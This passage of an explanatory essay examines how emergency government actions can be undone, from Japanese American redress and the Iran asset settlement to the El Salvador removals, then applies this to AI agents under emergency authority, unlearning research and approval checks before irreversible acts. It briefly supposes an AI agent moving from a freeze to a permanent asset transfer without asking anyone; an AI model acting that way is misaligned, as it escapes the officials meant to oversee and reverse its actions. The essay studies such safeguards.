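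The Civil Liberties Act of 1988 used a simpler method, an apology and $20,000 for each survivor. A flat sum requires no proof of individual loss, but it ignores how much people's losses differed. Someone held for three years received about $18 a day. The Justice Department's *Ten Year Program to Compensate Japanese Americans Interned During World War II* (1999) puts the final total at more than $1.6 billion, paid to 82,219 people. Department staff accounted for almost 99 percent of the possible claimants, nearly half a century after the internment.

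To qualify, however, a person had to be alive on August 10, 1988, and many former detainees had died by then. The first payments went out in October 1990. The United States had also deported people of Japanese ancestry from Latin America and interned them, and most did not meet the Act's citizenship or residency rule. A court settlement promised them $5,000 each if any money remained. The government paid 145 of them before the fund ran out, leaving almost 400 waiting for Congress to provide more.

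*Receiving redress checks and apology*, a page from Densho's archive of Japanese American history, reports that few former detainees feel the apology erased what the government did, though many believe the admission of wrongdoing helped resolve feelings of shame. Payment depended on a later Congress choosing to act. An emergency statute could instead fix a daily rate of compensation for wrongful detention and set the money aside before anyone is arrested.

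### Iranian assets and American claims

Carter's 1979 freeze on Iranian property was at first reversible, because the assets stayed where they were. Justice Department lawyers noted that Congress knew when it drafted IEEPA that a president might freeze assets mainly to preserve them for later claims.

One of those claims came from Dames & Moore, an engineering firm. It said Iran's Atomic Energy Organization owed it $3.4 million for studying possible sites for a nuclear power plant. The government had licensed lawsuits against Iran, and a court attached the property of some Iranian banks, meaning the court reserved it to pay any judgment the firm might win.

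In January 1981 the United States agreed to cancel court attachments of Iranian assets and transfer the assets in return for the hostages' release. Dames & Moore's claim would go to a new international tribunal. The firm sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against it that July in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (reproduced by FindLaw).

Dames & Moore argued that IEEPA let a president freeze assets temporarily but not dispose of them permanently. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the statute also lets the president "direct and compel" transfers. An AI agent permitted to do everything IEEPA allows could therefore move from a freeze to a permanent transfer without asking anyone. No American court could undo the exchange once Iran had its money and the hostages had gone home.

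The claims were easier to restore because Ronald Reagan had suspended them instead of cancelling them. A claim would "revive" in American courts if the tribunal decided that it had no power to hear that claim. The settlement also secured the tribunal's awards with a billion dollars, but according to a U.S. Supreme Court transcript, the firm's lawyer told the justices that "none of us know" how certain the tribunal's results would be.

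The Court held that the Constitution did not require payment for the loss of the attachments, because the government's licenses had always been revocable and the firm had therefore never acquired a property right in the attachments. Justice Lewis Powell would have left that question open. The Court did not decide whether suspending the claim itself was a taking of property, but it confirmed that the firm could sue for compensation if it was.

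The ruling gives agencies a reason to label every permission they issue revocable, because the label can reduce what they owe when they withdraw the permission. A statute that promises compensation should base the amount on what people lost, regardless of the permission's terms.

### The border wall

After declaring the 2019 border emergency, the Trump administration planned to spend $6.1 billion in defense funds on barriers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Funding for Border Barriers*, $3.6 billion of that relied on emergency authority and $2.5 billion on an ordinary law about drug trafficking. The same agency's *Military Funding for Southwest Border Barriers* reports that the Pentagon postponed about 127 military construction projects to free the $3.6 billion and moved the money to 11 barrier projects.

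Biden ended the emergency on January 20, 2021. Money that the Pentagon had not yet committed could go back to the military projects. His proclamation did not terminate existing contracts, and a government that cancels a construction contract normally has to pay for the work done and for closing the site.

The finished barriers are harder to classify. From January 2017 through January 2021, federal agencies used all sources of funding to install about 458 miles of panels, and 81 percent of those miles replaced existing barriers, according to *Southwest Border* (2023), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Fully reversing those replacements would mean tearing down new fence and rebuilding the old one, which hardly anyone would want.

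Some of the damage could not be repaired. Axios' *Watchdog* (2023) reported that contractors damaged part of Monument Hill, a site sacred to local tribes, when they used explosives to make room for a wider patrol road. GAO describes blasting at a tribal burial site. Emergency money may not have paid for that work, but a project under emergency authority could do the same damage.

Stopping work caused problems too. GAO testified that the Department of Homeland Security later had to spend money on safety hazards at the construction sites and on finding ways to repair environmental damage. The pause also raised the question of whether Biden was unlawfully withholding money that Congress had approved for the wall. GAO concluded that he was not, because the delays came from meeting legal requirements and reassessing how much money the project needed. An AI agent stopping wall work when the emergency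 ended would have had to separate emergency projects from those Congress had funded in the ordinary way.

In July 2019, the Supreme Court lifted injunctions against spending $2.5 billion on border barriers while a lawsuit continued. The Congressional Research Service noted that it was unclear how a later ruling against the government would affect barriers already built. Disputed tariffs are easier to reverse because the government can refund them.

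### The removals to El Salvador

The Alien Enemies Act of 1798, a wartime law separate from the National Emergencies Act, lets a president detain and remove citizens of an enemy country during a declared war or an invasion. In March 2025, President Trump invoked it against Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang that he said had invaded the United States.

Lawyers for Venezuelans detained in Texas sued at 1:12 a.m. on March 15, before the government had published the proclamation. Judge James Boasberg called a hearing for 5 p.m. During the hearing, the government flew 252 Venezuelan men out of the country, including 137 who later became the class in the lawsuit, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). Boasberg said that any plane carrying the men "needs to be returned to the United States", according to *Will Trump Administration Officials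 Be Held Accountable for Defying a Court Order?* (Ansari and Meraji, 2026), written for the American Civil Liberties Union, which represents the men. He issued a written order at 7:25 p.m. Hours later, the government took the men off the planes in El Salvador, where guards locked them in the CECOT prison. The administration denies violating the order.

Reversal became harder at every stage.

| Where the men were | What bringing them back required |
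|---|---|
| On the ground in Texas | Cancelling the flights |
| In the air, or still aboard in El Salvador | An order to fly back |
| In CECOT, March to July 2025 | El Salvador's cooperation |
| In Venezuela or elsewhere from July 2025 | Finding each man, arranging travel and perhaps securing another government's cooperation |

The United States gave El Salvador $4.7 million for law enforcement, including the cost of holding the men. On July 18 El Salvador sent all 252 to Venezuela, which released ten Americans and eighty Venezuelan political prisoners in exchange. An appeals court then set aside an earlier order from Boasberg because the men were no longer in El Salvador.

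In December 2025 Boasberg ruled that the government had denied the 137 men due process. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026), from February, sets out what he thought he could still obtain for them. The government had to:

- give any man in a third country who asked to return a letter allowing him to board a commercial flight, and pay his fare
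- admit into custody any man who reached a US port of entry
- return passports and identity papers it still held, and try to recover those it had sent to El Salvador

The men could also file their challenges from abroad. Boasberg did not order flights for those still in Venezuela because of foreign policy concerns. Anyone who came back would go straight into detention and might be deported again if he lost his case. Even so, all but one of the 91 men their lawyers had reached wanted to continue the challenge, according to Law360's *J.G.G. et al v. TRUMP et al*.

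The government appealed, and in September 2026 the three appeals judges appeared divided. Judge A. Raymond Randolph suggested that the men already had their remedy, since habeas corpus ends confinement and they were no longer confined (Associated Press' *Appeals court appears divided in case over Venezuelan migrants deported* (2026)). Their lawyer replied that the remedy was to come back to the United States, not to be free in a country they had fled. Judge Neomi Rao doubted that the United States had enough control over the men in El Salvador for its courts to hear the case. Four days later, the full appeals court heard arguments over whether Boasberg could continue investigating officials for contempt, but punishing officials would not restore anything the men had lost.

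Boasberg could restore only the hearing each man should have had before the flight. A hearing might establish that a man was never a gang member, but it can't undo his four months in CECOT. The courts also haven't settled whether Trump could use the Alien Enemies Act this way. ABC News' *Appeals court dismisses case challenging Alien Enemies Act* (2026) reports that an appeals court dismissed another challenge in August 2026 without deciding the question.

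The case suggests that officials classifying an action in advance should treat it as irreversible if reversing it would need the consent of anyone outside the government's control.

### Disclosed information and trained models

Suppose an emergency order lets an AI agent read a firm's emails, and the order then lapses. Revoking the agent's access stops it from opening more emails but does nothing about the ones it has already read. Zhou and Zhang point out that information an agent has stored needs separate controls on its use and release, and that revocation can't recall what has already reached a recipient.

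The agency can delete its own copies and the agent's notes. If the agent has sent a summary to a foreign police force, the agency can ask the police to delete it but can't easily check whether they did, and they may already have arrested someone. With a list of recipients, the agency would at least know whom to ask, and the firm would know what had happened.

If the agency has trained a model on the emails, deleting them leaves the model unchanged, because training has spread their influence over its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. The most reliable remedy is to retrain without the emails, starting from a version of the model that predates them. That requires a saved copy and an accurate list of the training data, and it may be very expensive for a large model. Researchers have therefore looked for cheaper methods, called unlearning, to make a finished model behave as if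 it had never been trained on certain data.

Some methods for making a language model unlearn information mostly hide it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) tested methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. The treated models kept on average 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. Compressing them to 4-bit precision, a common way to make models cheaper to run, raised the figure to 83 percent. Compression rounds a model's weights, and unlearning had changed many of them so little that rounding erased the change.

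Lee and colleagues had more success in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). After unlearning, they added noise to a copy of the model and trained the copy to imitate the treated model's outputs. In small tests on language and arithmetic, the copy resisted attempts to recover the lost ability about as well as a model trained without the unwanted data, and the method used 60 to 80 percent as much computing power. But the tests involved removing broad abilities such as multiplication, which is a different task from removing one firm's emails.

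A regulator can also order the whole model deleted. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, made the photo app company Everalbum delete face recognition models it had built from users' photos. Deletion is thorough if there are no other copies, but it also destroys whatever a government agency lawfully put into its model. The agency could avoid this by never training on emergency records and instead keeping them in a separate database that its agents consult when needed, then deleting the database when the authority lapses.

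### Control before the act

Because so many actions cannot be reversed, restricting them beforehand is a more dependable protection. Suppose intelligence reports suggest that the importing firm is storing explosive chemicals for a sanctioned group. An emergency order requires an AI agent to freeze the firm's $300,000, seize $80,000 of chemicals and arrange the demolition of its $2 million warehouse.

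| Measure | Before acting | After a lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the account | The agent can act alone, but the firm can still pay wages | The agent lifts the freeze |
| Seize the chemicals | An official approves, and the agency stores them. If it has to sell them, the money goes into escrow | The agency returns the chemicals or the money, unless another law forbids it |
| Demolish the warehouse | Officials evacuate the area and inspect the building. A named official and a judge approve after 48 hours | If the building still stands, the approval ends. If not, the owners can claim compensation |

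Escrow means that a third party holds money until the parties meet agreed conditions. In the Iran settlement, Algeria's central bank was the escrow agent, and it would direct the Bank of England to pay out the money only when Iran released the hostages, according to a Justice Department legal opinion (1981). In the warehouse example, a court could hold the proceeds so that the agency could not spend them before a ruling on the seizure. Escrow keeps the money safe, but the exception for wages matters because the owner cannot use the money in the meantime, and a firm can go bankrupt while it waits.

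The demolition needs a separate permission, which the agent does not hold. A check at the commit point would then reject any demolition instruction that did not have both approvals, however confident the agent was.

Zhou and Zhang propose a similar sequence for data access. An agent first gets limited authority to explore, then looks for an adequate plan within that authority, and asks separately for anything more. In the warehouse case, the agent would look for a way to make the neighborhood safe without demolition, such as moving the chemicals, before asking to demolish anything. An official who gets fifty approval requests a day will probably stop reading them. Zhou and Zhang warn about repeated requests and suggest grouping steps that belong to a single decision.

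Whether 48 hours is too long to wait depends on the danger. If there is a 40 percent chance that an inspection will show the demolition to be unnecessary, waiting saves an average of 40 percent of $2 million, or $800,000. If the chance of an explosion during those 48 hours is 1 percent and it would do $50 million of damage, waiting costs an average of $500,000, so the agency should wait. If the chance is 3 percent, waiting costs an average of $1.5 million, so the agency should demolish at once.

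Evacuation changes the result because it reduces what could be lost. If moving people and valuable equipment away cuts the possible damage to $10 million, the expected loss from waiting is only $300,000, even if the chance of that damage is 3 percent. These figures are invented, and real officials would have to guess at them and weigh lives, which have no price. But the example shows why officials should usually try reversible measures first.

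### Emergencies that leave no time

Some emergencies require immediate action that cannot be undone. In December 1941, the US Army destroyed oil terminals in Manila as Japanese forces approached. Waiting 48 hours for a judge could have allowed Japanese forces to capture the terminals. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Caltex* (1952) that the government did not have to compensate the owners.

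For such cases, a statute can let a named official skip prior approval for one specific action. The official would have to record the reasons, a court would review them within days, and the owners would receive compensation, unlike in *Caltex*. A frightened official might still make a terrible decision, and a later review would not undo it.

But the harm from waiting often seems smaller than claims of urgency suggest. The army began removing Japanese Americans from the West Coast more than three months after Pearl Harbor, which left time for at least some individual hearings. The Venezuelan men were already in US detention when the planes took off. Keeping them there for the 14 days of Boasberg's order would have delayed their removal without releasing anyone.

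Officials could also avoid the approvals by giving an action a harmless label. They might call a demolition "site clearance", or renew a "temporary" freeze until the firm collapses. The statute should therefore classify actions by their effects and let someone outside the agency make the final decision on classification. Before an agency can classify a measure as restorable, it should have to reverse one in a realistic test. A freeze could also stop counting as restorable after 30 days, so that continuing it required the same approval as a seizure. Officials will still find gaps, particularly by dividing one irreversible step into many small ones, so the reviewer would need to consider their combined effect.

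Waiting can also cause harm that cannot be undone. If infections double every three days, delaying a quarantine by three days means about twice as many people are infected when it begins, and some of the additional patients may die. An approval rule therefore needs a default for when the approver does not answer in time. The default could be to go ahead with an evacuation or a short quarantine, which officials can lift later, but it should normally be to wait before a demolition.

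Stopping an agent the moment emergency authority lapses carries the same danger. The statute's transition period should let an agent that is halfway through delivering insulin to a flooded town finish.
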